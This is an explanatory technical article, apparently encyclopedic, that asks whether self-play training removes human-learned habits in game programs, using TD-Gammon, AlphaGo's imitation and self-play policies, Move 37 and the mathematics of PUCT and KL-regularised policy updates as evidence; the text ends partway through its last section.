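# Does self-play erase what game agents learned from human games?

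## Game-playing networks, human games and self-play

Programs that play board games can learn from records of human games, from games against themselves (self-play), or from human games first and then self-play. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used both. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recounts that it first learned plausible moves from the games of human experts and then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from completely random play. Training in two stages raises the general question of whether a second stage that rewards only winning erases the habits that the first stage copied from people.

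Most of the evidence comes from Go and chess. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board than the opponent. In chess, the aim is checkmate, an inescapable attack on the enemy king. Neither game has dice or hidden cards, and one player's win is always the other's loss.

### Networks, search and training

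A policy network is a neural network that assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. A value network estimates who will win from a position. Neither looks ahead by itself, so most programs add a search. In the classic design, a search function imitates the look-ahead that players do in their heads, and an evaluation function scores the positions that the search reaches. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. For decades the search was minimax, which tries every move as far ahead as time allows. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which arrived in 2006, deliberately samples only some lines of play.

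Programs like AlphaGo combine a policy network with search. The network's move probabilities give the search a starting guess, called the prior, and the search runs most of its simulations on moves that have a high prior or have scored well so far. The number of simulations a move receives is its visit count. If the policy was trained on human games, the search starts from a human prior, so moves that people rarely play get few visits at first.

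Imitation learning, also called supervised learning, takes positions from human games and adjusts the network to make the move the person played more probable, even if that move was a blunder. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as an agent interacting with copies or past versions of itself. In games like these, the agent's reward is the result of the game, regardless of what a person would have played.

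The usual scale for playing strength is Elo. If one player's rating is $d$ points above another's, the stronger player's expected score is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

so a 200-point gap means about a 75% chance of winning, with draws counting half. Elo carries no information about style. For that, researchers mostly use move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a model's top move is the one a person played. A finer measure is KL divergence, which compares whole sets of move probabilities. For human probabilities $p$ and network probabilities $q$ it is $\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$ over all moves $a$, and it is zero only when the two agree exactly. Some training methods also use KL divergence as a brake, penalising the network for leaving a fixed policy, usually one learned from people. That fixed policy is the anchor policy.

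### The same move for different reasons

Move-matching accuracy scores an agent on whether it picks the same move as human players, regardless of why. For example, in the chess opening called the Ruy Lopez, White's bishop can capture a knight on c6 (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6 4.Bxc6), and Black can retake with the b-pawn or the d-pawn. Experienced players mostly choose the d-pawn. Some remember that the books recommend it. Others understand that it opens a path for Black's queen, so if White's knight then takes the pawn on e5, the queen can go to d4, attack both the knight and White's pawn on e4, and win the pawn back. A network trained by imitation would choose the d-pawn because the people in its data did, while a self-play network would choose it because its games went better afterwards.

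If White castles on the next move, the trick stops working and Black has to protect the e5 pawn. Otherwise White's knight takes the pawn, Black's queen comes to d4, and the knight retreats to f3, attacking the queen. If the queen then takes on e4, White's rook moves to e1 and pins the queen to Black's king. A player who understood the trick can see that it no longer works, but one who only remembered that the pawn was safe may leave it undefended, and a network that imitates such players closely enough will do the same. Different reasons for a move lead to different play only in some positions, and an ordinary sample of games may contain few of them.

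The measure also misleads in smaller ways. Everyone finds the move when only one is sensible, so a sample full of such positions makes any competent program look human. If people split 45 to 40 between two good moves, a network that ranks the same two moves in the opposite order misses the more popular one every time, though its behaviour is nearly identical to theirs. KL divergence fixes this last problem because it compares the full distributions of moves, but it doesn't show whether the network and people choose moves for the same reasons.

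### Moves, errors and concepts

A program can be human-like in at least three ways, and it may be human-like in one without the others. It may choose the moves people choose, make the same mistakes in the same kinds of position and about as often, or use the concepts people use, such as king safety in chess. A very strong chess program agrees with grandmasters in many positions because good players converge on good moves, yet it does not lose pieces the way a club player does. Maia, a family of chess networks trained to predict the moves of players at a given rating, is meant to reproduce their errors as well as their good moves.

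Concepts are harder to observe, since they have to be read out of the network's internal workings or inferred from many decisions. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, which learned chess through self-play without human games, and extracted concepts that may go beyond existing human knowledge. They showed four top grandmasters positions typical of each concept, and the grandmasters got better at solving them. The group was small, but the result suggests that humans can learn some concepts that a program developed through self-play alone.

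### What counts as erasure

A disposition here is a stable tendency to choose some moves over others in a given kind of position. Self-play has erased a human disposition if the network had it after imitation learning and no longer has it after self-play. Both conditions need evidence. A program like AlphaGo Zero, which trained on no human games, may play in a very unhuman way, but its style cannot show that self-play removes human dispositions, because it had none to begin with.

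A habit learned from human games may survive self-play for several reasons. It may be good play, in which case self-play reinforces it. It may win as often as the alternatives, so that a reward for winning gives no reason to change it. Or training may never have tested it, because the positions in which it would lose the game did not come up. An untested habit can leave a blind spot, a kind of position that a strong program misjudges consistently enough for an opponent to exploit. Beating its own past versions does not guarantee that a program is free of blind spots. Zhang and colleagues point out that some games are non-transitive, like rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C.

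The clearest way to tell whether self-play erased a habit learned from human games is to compare three networks of the same design: one trained only by imitation, the same network after further self-play, and one trained by self-play from random weights. If all three share a habit, it is probably good play, or at least something self-play arrives at anyway, and there is no particular reason to credit the human games for it. If the first two share a habit that the third lacks, the human games have had a lasting effect. If only the imitation network has the habit, self-play erased it. One run of each is thin evidence, since two from-scratch runs can also differ by chance. Few studies include all three networks, which is much of the reason the published results are hard to interpret.

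### Neurogammon and TD-Gammon

By the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, had built two backgammon programs, one that learned from experts and another that learned by playing against itself. In backgammon, each player races fifteen checkers around a track of 24 points according to dice rolls. An opponent can hit a lone checker, called a blot, and send it back to the start, and a player who holds a row of points can block the other's way.

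The expert-trained program was Neurogammon, whose networks learned from expert data sets. Their input was the bare board plus hand-made features for concepts that experts considered important. *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (Tesauro, 1989) reports that Neurogammon won all five of its matches at the first Computer Olympiad in London, becoming the first learning program to win a tournament.

TD-Gammon learned from its own games. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a single network that estimates the outcome of a position. At each turn the program scored the position after every legal move and played the best one, for both sides. After each move it changed its weights $w$ by

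$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

where $Y_t$ is the network's estimate at step $t$, $\alpha$ is a small learning rate, and $\lambda$ sets how far a correction reaches back to earlier positions. In words, if the estimate rises from one move to the next, the earlier estimate was too low, and the rule raises it. At the end of the game the true result takes the place of $Y_{t+1}$. The weights began at random, and the first games dragged on for hundreds or thousands of moves where human games take 50 to 60.

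The best comparison of human data with self-play is an earlier experiment. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro gave networks the same raw description of the board, without hand-made expert features, and trained some by self-play and others on more than 15,000 positions labeled with experts' choices. The best self-play network won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, a program from Sun Microsystems, and the best expert-trained network won 59.4%. (A decent intermediate human wins about 60%, an expert about 75%.) The self-play network won 55% of 10,000 games between the two. It also won half its games against Neurogammon, which did use the hand-made features. However, the self-play network trained on 200,000 games of about 50 moves each, or roughly ten million positions, so the gap reflects the amount of experience as well as its source.

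The two networks also differed in style. The self-play network favoured running and tactical exchanges, while the expert-trained network played a quieter blocking game, which Tesauro judged closer to human expert play. This style hurt the expert-trained network because its blocking plans often led to complicated positions that it could not evaluate. It had learned which plans experts choose but not how to carry them out. A self-play learner at least gets practice in the positions its own strategy produces.

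Adding Neurogammon's features to the self-play network raised its score to 73% against Gammontool and nearly 60% against Neurogammon. This version became the basis for TD-Gammon. In 1991, TD-Gammon lost 13 points over 51 games against top players, roughly a quarter of a point per game. A later version, with more training and a two-move search, lost 7 points over 38 games, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

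TD-Gammon was given human concepts as input features but was not trained on human moves. A network may be able to learn some of those concepts without people. In the best network without these features, Tesauro found one hidden unit that responded to the state of the race and another that responded to the chances of an attack, both of which a backgammon player would recognise.

TD-Gammon's moves departed from expert practice, most famously in the opening. For some 30 years nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", moving a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point, where it risks a hit for the chance of a strong blocking point. TD-Gammon rated "splitting" higher, which uses the 1 to separate the two rearmost checkers. In 1992 Robertie published the program's analysis, a rollout that played each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different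 dice. Because TD-Gammon made the moves in these rollouts, they were not an independent check on its choice, although experts had come to trust rollouts even from much weaker programs. A few top players tried the split and won tournaments with it, and by 1995, on Tesauro's account, slotting had virtually disappeared from tournament play.

Results from later programs supported only part of the verdict. Keith (2006), in *Backgammon Openings*, analyzed the same choices with GNU Backgammon at its highest level and surveyed about 2,500 online games for each roll from 1994 to 2004, mostly between advanced players and experts. Equity is the average number of points a play wins per game.

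| Opening roll | Equity of slot | Equity of split | Players who slotted | Players who split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | +0.0088 | +0.0045 | 35.6% | 60.1% |
| 4-1 | −0.0063 | +0.0024 | 20.3% | 74.5% |
| 5-1 | −0.0031 | +0.0056 | 23.8% | 72.8% |

For 2-1 the old human move, the slot, ranked first again, and Keith reports that most experts had gone back to it. eXtreme Gammon's opening book *Opening at 4 away*, made with another strong program, also ranks the slot first for 2-1 at one particular match score, by a wider margin of 0.039. Every gap in Keith's figures is below a hundredth of a point, so an objective that rewards points won barely distinguishes these moves, and a slightly stronger or weaker network can rank either one first. Keith warns that a rollout finds the play that works best when the computer plays itself.

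TD-Gammon started from random weights and never had the slotting habit, so self-play did not erase it. Human players had the habit and gave it up. Their change of mind also affects any measure of human-likeness that compares an agent with current experts. A frozen copy of TD-Gammon would have disagreed with nearly every expert about an opening 2-1 in 1990, agreed with nearly every one in 1995, and disagreed with most of them again by 2006.

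## AlphaGo: a policy learned from human moves

Unlike TD-Gammon, AlphaGo started from human games, which makes it a better test of whether self-play removes human habits. DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, used a different version for each of the program's two best-known matches. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, 5 games to 0 in October 2015. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol 4 games to 1 the following March, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016).

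### Imitating players on KGS

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo Fan's training began with 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server. KGS ranked the players 6 to 9 dan (dan grades are above kyu, the beginners' grades). Secondary accounts often call these professional games. The team called the moves "expert" in 2016, but *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) labels the same data as amateur games. Any human habits AlphaGo picked up therefore came mainly from strong amateurs playing online.

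The policy network had 13 layers. For each position $s$ and the move $a$ that the person played there, training changed the network's weights $\sigma$ by

$$\Delta\sigma \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(a \mid s)}{\partial \sigma}$$

which makes that move slightly more probable. After about three weeks on 50 graphics processors, the best version picked the human move in 57.0% of positions it had not trained on. The best result from other groups at the time was 44.4%.

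AlphaGo played its matches with a smaller network than the one that scored 57.0%. The match network scored 55.4% and took 5 milliseconds per position. The 57.0% figure came from averaging the larger network's output over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took 55 milliseconds per position. Without search, this more accurate setup won 69% of its games against the match network. When each supplied the priors for AlphaGo's search, it won 5%, because the slower network left time for far fewer simulations. So even among networks trained only to imitate, the one that played better without search did not always make the search stronger.

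The team also trained a much cruder policy on 8 million positions from human games on another server, Tygem. It used only small patterns of stones and matched the human move 24.2% of the time, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds. AlphaGo used it for rollouts, which play a position out to the end of the game.

### Self-play from the human starting point

For the self-play stage, the team copied the imitation policy into a second network with the same structure and let it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Drawing opponents from a pool kept the network from specialising against its latest self. After each game, training changed the weights $\rho$ for every move in it by

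$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

where $z_t$ is $+1$ if the player who made the move went on to win and $-1$ if that player lost. Apart from $z_t$, this is the imitation rule. Imitation always makes the recorded human move more probable. Here the move is the network's own choice, and the result of the game decides whether its probability goes up or down.

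This rule neither rewards nor penalizes a move for being human. The network learns only from moves it plays. If the imitation policy gives a good move a probability of one in 10,000, self-play will almost never try it, so the network has little chance to learn that it is good. Changes learned in one position also affect play in similar ones, so the human starting point is not a hard limit. Still, this stage lasted only a day, with 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games.

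The self-play policy won more than 80% of its games against the imitation policy. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. An earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

These win rates are weak evidence of how human the self-play policy still was. Silver and colleagues had two of the three networks needed for the comparison, one trained by imitation and the same one after self-play, but they did not report how often the self-play network still matched human moves. Even the 80% win rate is ambiguous, because in these games the self-play network drew its moves at random from its own probabilities instead of always playing the most probable one. A network that plays this way sometimes chooses its fifth or tenth most probable move, so it gets stronger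 by putting more probability on its top moves, even if they are the same human moves as before. If the imitation policy drew its moves the same way, some of the 80% may come from this effect, but the published numbers are not enough to tell how much.

### The value network and the search

The team first tried training the value network on the KGS games, but it memorised them, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games contain far less information about winning than 29.4 million independent positions would.

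The team then generated more than 30 million new games and took a single position from each. In each game, the imitation policy played both sides up to a randomly chosen point. The program then made one completely random legal move, and the self-play policy played the rest. The value network learned to predict the final result from the position right after the random move. Its error was now 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones. The data included no results from human games, but the moves before the random one came from a network trained to imitate human players.

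During a match, a tree search combined these parts. Each simulation walks down the tree of possible moves, at every step taking the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus, which is proportional to the move's prior and shrinks as the move collects visits. When the search adds a new position to the tree, a policy network supplies the priors for the moves there. The search scores positions at the edge of the tree by

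$$V(s) = (1-\lambda)\,v(s) + \lambda z$$

where $v(s)$ is the value network's estimate, $z$ is the result of one rollout, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, so the two count equally. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

### Why the weaker policy guided the search

The AlphaGo team had two policies that could supply the move priors, one trained to imitate human moves and one trained by self-play. The self-play policy won four out of five games against the imitation policy, but the team used the imitation policy. Silver and colleagues report that it worked better inside AlphaGo, "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", while reinforcement learning optimises for the single best one.

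Suppose a position has three good moves that win 52%, 51% and 50% of the time, and that people play them 40%, 35% and 25% of the time. An imitation policy learns roughly those percentages. Self-play raises the probability of the move that wins 52% and does nothing to preserve the other two, so if training ran long enough, nearly all the probability would end up on one move. That is ideal for a network that plays without looking ahead, as long as that move really is the best. A search can correct the network when it's wrong, but only if the better move has enough prior probability to get some visits, which is more likely when the prior is spread out.

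The explanation is plausible, but the paper qualifies it with "presumably" and doesn't test it. It reports no win rate for the imitation policy against the self-play policy inside the search, and it doesn't measure how concentrated either one was. One detail of the method supports the premise. In games generated for the value network, the imitation policy played the early moves because its choices were "noisier" and made the positions more varied. The self-play policy was also no slower, since the two networks had the same structure.

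There are other possible explanations for why the imitation policy worked better in the search. The self-play policy trained against opponents that did not search, so it may have learned moves that work well against players who don't look ahead. The search settings may also have suited the imitation policy better. For example, the team adjusted the priors with a temperature of 0.67. On the usual convention, a temperature below 1 makes a distribution more concentrated, which would mean that the human policy was a little too spread out for the search. The paper's explanation could still hold, because the best spread could lie between the two policies, but "more diverse is better" would be too simple. A direct test would be to flatten the self-play policy until it was as spread out as the imitation policy, then run the search with each. If the difference in strength disappeared, diversity would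 be the likely cause.

AlphaGo did, however, play better with a value network trained on the self-play policy's games than with one trained on the imitation policy's games. A stronger player's results are a better guide to who is winning, and a value network doesn't need to suggest a variety of moves.

Short descriptions of AlphaGo tend to leave out this division of labour. In Google Research's *AlphaGo*, an announcement for general readers, the policy network narrows the search to the moves "most likely to lead to a win". That network had been trained only to predict which moves a person was likely to play. The 2017 paper's summary of AlphaGo Fan describes a policy trained by imitation and then refined by self-play, which can suggest that the refined version guided the search.

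The human prior in AlphaGo's search was never trained by self-play. DeepMind trained a policy by self-play, found that it made the search weaker, and kept the original. For the question of erasure, this matters more than the win rates, because the prior's presence in the search is not evidence that it survived self-play.

### Move 37

AlphaGo's most famous move was move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol. It was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge, with a black stone placed diagonally above a white stone on the fourth line. Players usually make shoulder hits against third-line stones, because pressing on a fourth-line stone lets the opponent take a lot of territory along the side. Hassabis recalls that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake, and that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

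Accounts of the move usually add that AlphaGo's policy network gave it a probability of about one in 10,000. The figure comes from David Silver, who led the project and gave it to journalists around the time of the match. The 2016 paper came out in January, before the match, so it couldn't include the figure, and Hassabis gives no probability in his retrospective. The number therefore rests on Silver's account of what the team saw in the program's records, which he was in a position to know but readers can't check.

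Move 37 was less unusual than its reported probability of one in 10,000 suggests, even though a random choice among the roughly 325 empty points would have produced it about 30 times as often. A policy network puts most of its probability on a few moves, so the great majority of points get almost nothing. When Silver and colleagues published the network's probabilities for a position from a game against Fan Hui, they printed only those above 0.1%, ten times the figure for Move 37. The figure is also a prediction about the KGS players in the training data, and a top professional might have considered the move more often than they would.

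AlphaGo could still find the move because its search never completely rules out a legal move. A low prior delays the first visits, but once the move is visited, the value network and the rollouts score the positions that follow. If the scores are good, the move's average result leads the search to run more simulations on it, until the low prior no longer matters. The match version of AlphaGo Fan also kept searching if the move with the most visits did not have the best average result. This helped with strong moves that had tiny priors, because their visits were likely to lag behind their results.

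Assuming that AlphaGo Lee took its priors from an imitation policy, as AlphaGo Fan did, Move 37 is poor evidence that self-play removed human habits. The policy network, trained on human games, still gave the move a very low probability of being played by a human, and that estimate was probably right. The search chose the move anyway. Hassabis calls the move a display of the system's ability to go beyond mimicking human experts, which is true of the whole program but not of its policy network. The value network, the rollouts and the depth of the search could each have been decisive, but DeepMind's 2017 paper does not break down the evaluation of this move.

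The move seems to have been good as well as surprising. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) describes an analysis by KataGo, a later program that learned Go mainly by self-play. KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. This is only one program's analysis of one position, but it makes it less likely that the move was an accident of AlphaGo's training.

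Move 37 was unusual, so it doesn't show how human AlphaGo's other moves were. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Hui, 2017), co-written by Fan Hui, who lost to AlphaGo in 2015, gives a better idea of its ordinary play. It reports that AlphaGo, which first trained on human data, usually plays modern joseki, the standard sequences of moves in the corners. It also describes two departures from them. AlphaGo invaded the corner early in the game, at the point three lines from each edge. Textbooks advised against this because the usual follow-up gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. By leaving out the last few exchanges, AlphaGo kept the corner territory and gave away less influence. In the "Magic Sword", a complicated family of joseki, AlphaGo often gave up access to the outside in return for territory. Professionals soon tried both ideas in their own games, as backgammon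 players had done with TD-Gammon's opening.

Baker and Hui wrote a year after the match in Seoul, so some of the games they discuss may come from a newer version than AlphaGo Lee. Playing joseki also doesn't prove that AlphaGo learned them from people, since AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without human games, arrived at several of them too.

### AlphaGo Lee and the parts that stayed human

The biggest change between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee was in the value network. According to Silver and colleagues in 2017, AlphaGo Lee's value network learned from fast games that the whole program, including search, played against itself. AlphaGo Fan's had learned from games that the policy network played without search. The team also repeated the procedure several times, putting each trained value network into the program and training the next one on new games played by the improved program. Each round's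 results came from a stronger player, so they were better evidence of who was winning. Silver and colleagues call this an initial step towards the method they later used for AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaGo Lee was much stronger than AlphaGo Fan. In DeepMind's tournament at five seconds per move, it had an Elo rating of 3,739 against 3,144, a gap that corresponds to an expected score of about 97%. The new training procedure was not the only reason, since AlphaGo Lee also had larger networks, which were trained for longer and ran on TPUs, Google's specialised chips, which evaluated positions faster.

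The 2017 paper lists no change to the source of the priors and describes AlphaGo Lee as similar to AlphaGo Fan in most other ways. Both programs therefore probably relied on people in the same places, though the paper does not state this outright. The 2016 team also measured the effect of removing each main part of AlphaGo Fan. The complete program was rated 2,890 on a single machine.

| Part of AlphaGo Fan | What it learned from | Rating without it |
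|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy, which sets the priors | KGS games | 2,077 |
| Rollout policy | Tygem games | 2,177 |
| Value network | Self-play games, with early moves by the imitation policy | 2,416 |

Two of the three parts learned directly from human games, and removing either one weakened AlphaGo more than removing the value network did. The inputs also contained human knowledge. Besides the stones on the board, the networks received features that people had chosen, such as whether a move would capture stones in a "ladder", a chase that can run across the whole board.

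The ratings measure how much the program depended on these parts, not how much it depended on human data. Without the imitation policy, the search fell back on a simple policy based on patterns of stones, so the 813-point loss reflects the difference between a good prior and a crude one. Measuring what the human games contributed would require replacing the imitation policy with an equally large network that had learned some other way. The closest substitute in the 2016 paper is the self-play policy, but its training started from the imitation policy's weights.

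The self-play policy influenced AlphaGo Fan's moves only through the value network, which was trained on that policy's games. AlphaGo Lee's value network was trained on the full program's games instead. If the priors in those games still came from the imitation policy, a network trained on human moves guided the search in every one of them.

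## How search and retraining change a starting policy

In 2017, AlphaGo Zero used its search results to retrain the policy that guided the search, which AlphaGo Fan had not done. Training moves the policy network towards the moves that the search visited most, and the retrained network then guides later searches. AlphaGo Zero's first network had random weights, but the same procedure can start from any policy. DeepMind started a related program, AlphaGo Master, from a network trained on human games.

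### One turn of the loop

Silver and colleagues use a single network that takes a position $s$ and returns move probabilities $p$ and a value $v$, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Before each move of a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations. At every position it passes through, a simulation follows the move $a$ that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

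This formula, called PUCT, is almost the same rule that AlphaGo Fan used. $Q(s,a)$ is the move's average result so far. The rest is the bonus, in which $P(s,a)$ is the prior, $N(s,a)$ the visit count and $c_{\text{puct}}$ a constant. Every simulation raises the numerator, but the denominator rises only when the move is visited, so the bonus keeps growing while the move goes unvisited. If all moves have the same $Q$, their visit counts end up roughly proportional to their priors.

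When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the program adds the result to the average of every move along the path. After the last simulation, the program converts the visit counts into search probabilities

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

For the first 30 moves of a game, the temperature $\tau$ is 1, so the program picks each move with probability equal to its share of the search visits. After that, $\tau$ is close to zero and the program plays the most visited move.

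When the game ends, each position becomes a training example with its search probabilities $\pi$ and the final result $z$, seen from the side of the player to move. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term, the value term, penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities equal the search's, and the third keeps the weights small. Silver and colleagues also trained an imitation network with this loss. They replaced the search probabilities used in self-play with a target $\pi$ of 1 for the move the person had played, and they gave the value term a lower weight.

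Each training batch comes from the most recent 500,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over generating games. Training uses no human games, and the 55% test measures only strength. A starting policy learned from human games can therefore affect later networks only through what remains of it in the weights and in the recent games.

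### Search as a choice with a penalty

PUCT came out of experiments rather than a derivation, but Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, found that its visit counts approximately solve a well-defined problem. Write $q$ for the list of $Q$ values in a position, $\pi_\theta$ for the network's prior, and $y$ for any way of dividing probability among the legal moves. The visit shares approach the $y$ that maximises

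$$q^{\top}y - \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta, y)$$

The first term is the average value of a move drawn from $y$, and on its own it would put everything on the best move. The second is a penalty for leaving the prior. Its weight is

$$\lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}$$

where $N$ is the number of simulations, $|A|$ the number of legal moves and $c$ the constant from PUCT. Once there are more simulations than legal moves, $\lambda_N$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a longer search relies more on the values it has found and less on the prior.

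Grill and colleagues prove that each simulation goes to the move for which one more visit would raise this objective fastest, and that this move's share of the visits is never above its share in the exact solution. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) describes the same solution as the division of visits at which every move has the same PUCT score.

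Because the prior comes first in $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta, y)$, the penalty is infinite if $y$ gives zero probability to a move with nonzero prior probability. The search therefore never completely abandons such a move. Frankston and Howard illustrate this with two slot machines that pay +1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and −1 otherwise. The worse machine's share of the pulls falls only as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

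This order of arguments also puts only a small penalty on raising the probability of moves with a tiny prior. Suppose the prior favours one move over another by 10,000 to 1, and the search splits its visits evenly between them. The KL divergence is about 0.69 with the prior first, but about 3.9 with the arguments reversed, as in many reinforcement learning methods. PUCT can therefore promote a move that people rarely play at a fairly small penalty, provided that the search has visited the move and found it good.

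Visit counts match the exact solution only loosely. The proven bound on the gap for any one move is $(|A|-1)/(|A|+N)$, or about 18 percentage points with 362 legal moves and 1,600 simulations. The proof also assumes that the solution stays fixed during the search, but in practice the $Q$ values keep changing. Visit counts are whole numbers, so after a short search they can represent only a few different probabilities. Grill and colleagues tested how much this matters on the video game Ms Pacman, which has at most 18 actions. With five simulations per move, a program that used the exact solution learned much better than one that used visit counts, mostly because its training targets were better. The two became comparable at around 24 simulations.

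The analysis applies to raw visit shares, which correspond to a temperature of $\tau = 1$. If the near-zero temperature that AlphaGo Zero uses after move 30 also applies to its training targets, as the 2017 description implies, those targets put all the probability on the most visited move. A human move that received 83% of the visits would then become a target of 100%, even if the search had shifted visits away from it. Retraining would therefore strengthen the human habit unless a single search gave the better move the most visits.

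### A worked example

A slightly different update makes the effect of many rounds easy to follow:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{q(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

This operator solves the same kind of problem with the two arguments of the KL term swapped, so it is a simplification of what AlphaGo Zero does, but some programs do use it. According to *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026), it is the operator in Gumbel AlphaZero, a later variant that no longer uses visit counts as its training target.

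Suppose an imitation network has learned to play move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, as people do. Suppose also that B is better by 0.05 on the value scale and that $\lambda$ is 0.1, which corresponds to about 100 simulations for PUCT with $c = 1$ and two legal moves. If the network learns each target perfectly and the values stay the same, each round multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{-0.05/0.1}$, or about 0.61.

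| Round | Odds of A to B, B better by 0.05 | Odds of A to B, moves equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 9 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 9 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 9 |

B leads after five rounds, and the human preference for A goes on shrinking towards nothing. With a gap $\Delta$ in value, the number of rounds needed is

$$k > \frac{\lambda \ln(\text{starting odds})}{\Delta}$$

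The number of rounds B needs to take the lead grows only with the logarithm of the starting odds against it, so a much stronger habit does not last much longer. Even at 10,000 to 1, B takes the lead after 19 rounds. The difference in quality between the moves matters more. If B were better by only 0.005, it would take 44 rounds to overcome odds of 9 to 1. If the moves are equally good, the odds stay at 9 to 1 for ever, although the human preference has no effect on results.

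The exact solution for PUCT gives similar results at this $\lambda$. B's share rises from 10% to 17% in the first round, compared with 15.5% under the simpler update, and B leads after four rounds instead of five. If B starts at odds of 10,000 to 1 against, it leads after 15 rounds instead of 19. The two formulas differ more when the gap in value exceeds $\lambda$. With 1,600 simulations and $c = 1$, $\lambda_N$ is about 0.025, and the exact solution gives B at least half of the probability in one round, however small its prior was. The simpler update would multiply B's odds by only about 7.

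### Moving and fixed anchors

In this example the KL penalty measures the distance from the latest policy, so the anchor moves every round. Once B has risen from 10% to 15.5%, the next round treats 15.5% as normal and penalises only further change. Writing out all the rounds at once shows the consequence:

$$\pi_k(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{q_1(a) + \dots + q_k(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

The human policy $\pi_0$ counts once, while the values from each round add up. *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) presents an algorithm that relies on this property, estimating the average of all past values instead of storing each one.

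Now suppose the penalty always measures distance from the original human policy. The first round is the same, and the odds fall from 9:1 to 5.5:1. In the second round, the calculation starts again from 9:1 with the same values, so it gives 5.5:1 again. A therefore keeps about 85% of the probability however long training continues.

With a moving anchor, $\lambda$ sets how fast the policy changes, and a move with any consistent advantage eventually dominates. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) describes the fast extreme, where very large steps make the update choose the move with the highest value. With a fixed anchor, $\lambda$ sets where the policy ends up. In the example, B would overtake A only if $\lambda$ were below about 0.023. A fixed anchor preserves a human habit more strongly the more common it was among people and the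 less value it gives up.

Some methods use both penalties, and *Mirror descent actor-critic methods for entropy regularised MDPs in general spaces* (2026) analyses them together. If each has a weight of 0.1 in the example, the odds fall to 7.0, then 6.2, then 5.8, approaching the same limit of 5.5. The fixed anchor determines this limit, while the moving anchor slows the approach to it.

AlphaGo Fan's search could depart from the policy trained to imitate human games, and departed further with more simulations, but each new search started from the same human probabilities. Retraining in the AlphaGo Zero style changes those starting probabilities. A program that starts from human games and then trains this way should lose any human preference that worsens its expected result, if the search keeps detecting the harm. Researchers who want to keep human behaviour during self-play, as in StarCraft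 and Diplomacy, keep the program's policy close to a fixed one learned from human games. Others adjust how much weight a human prior has in the search.

### Moves the search never tries

The example takes B's value as given, but the search has to visit B to learn it. If B starts with the same $Q$ as the favourite, PUCT first visits it when the number of simulations exceeds roughly the ratio of the favourite's prior to B's. That takes about nine simulations at 9 to 1 and about 10,000 at 10,000 to 1, far more than AlphaGo Zero's 1,600. In the second case the search never visits B, so B's target is zero and training lowers its probability instead of raising it.

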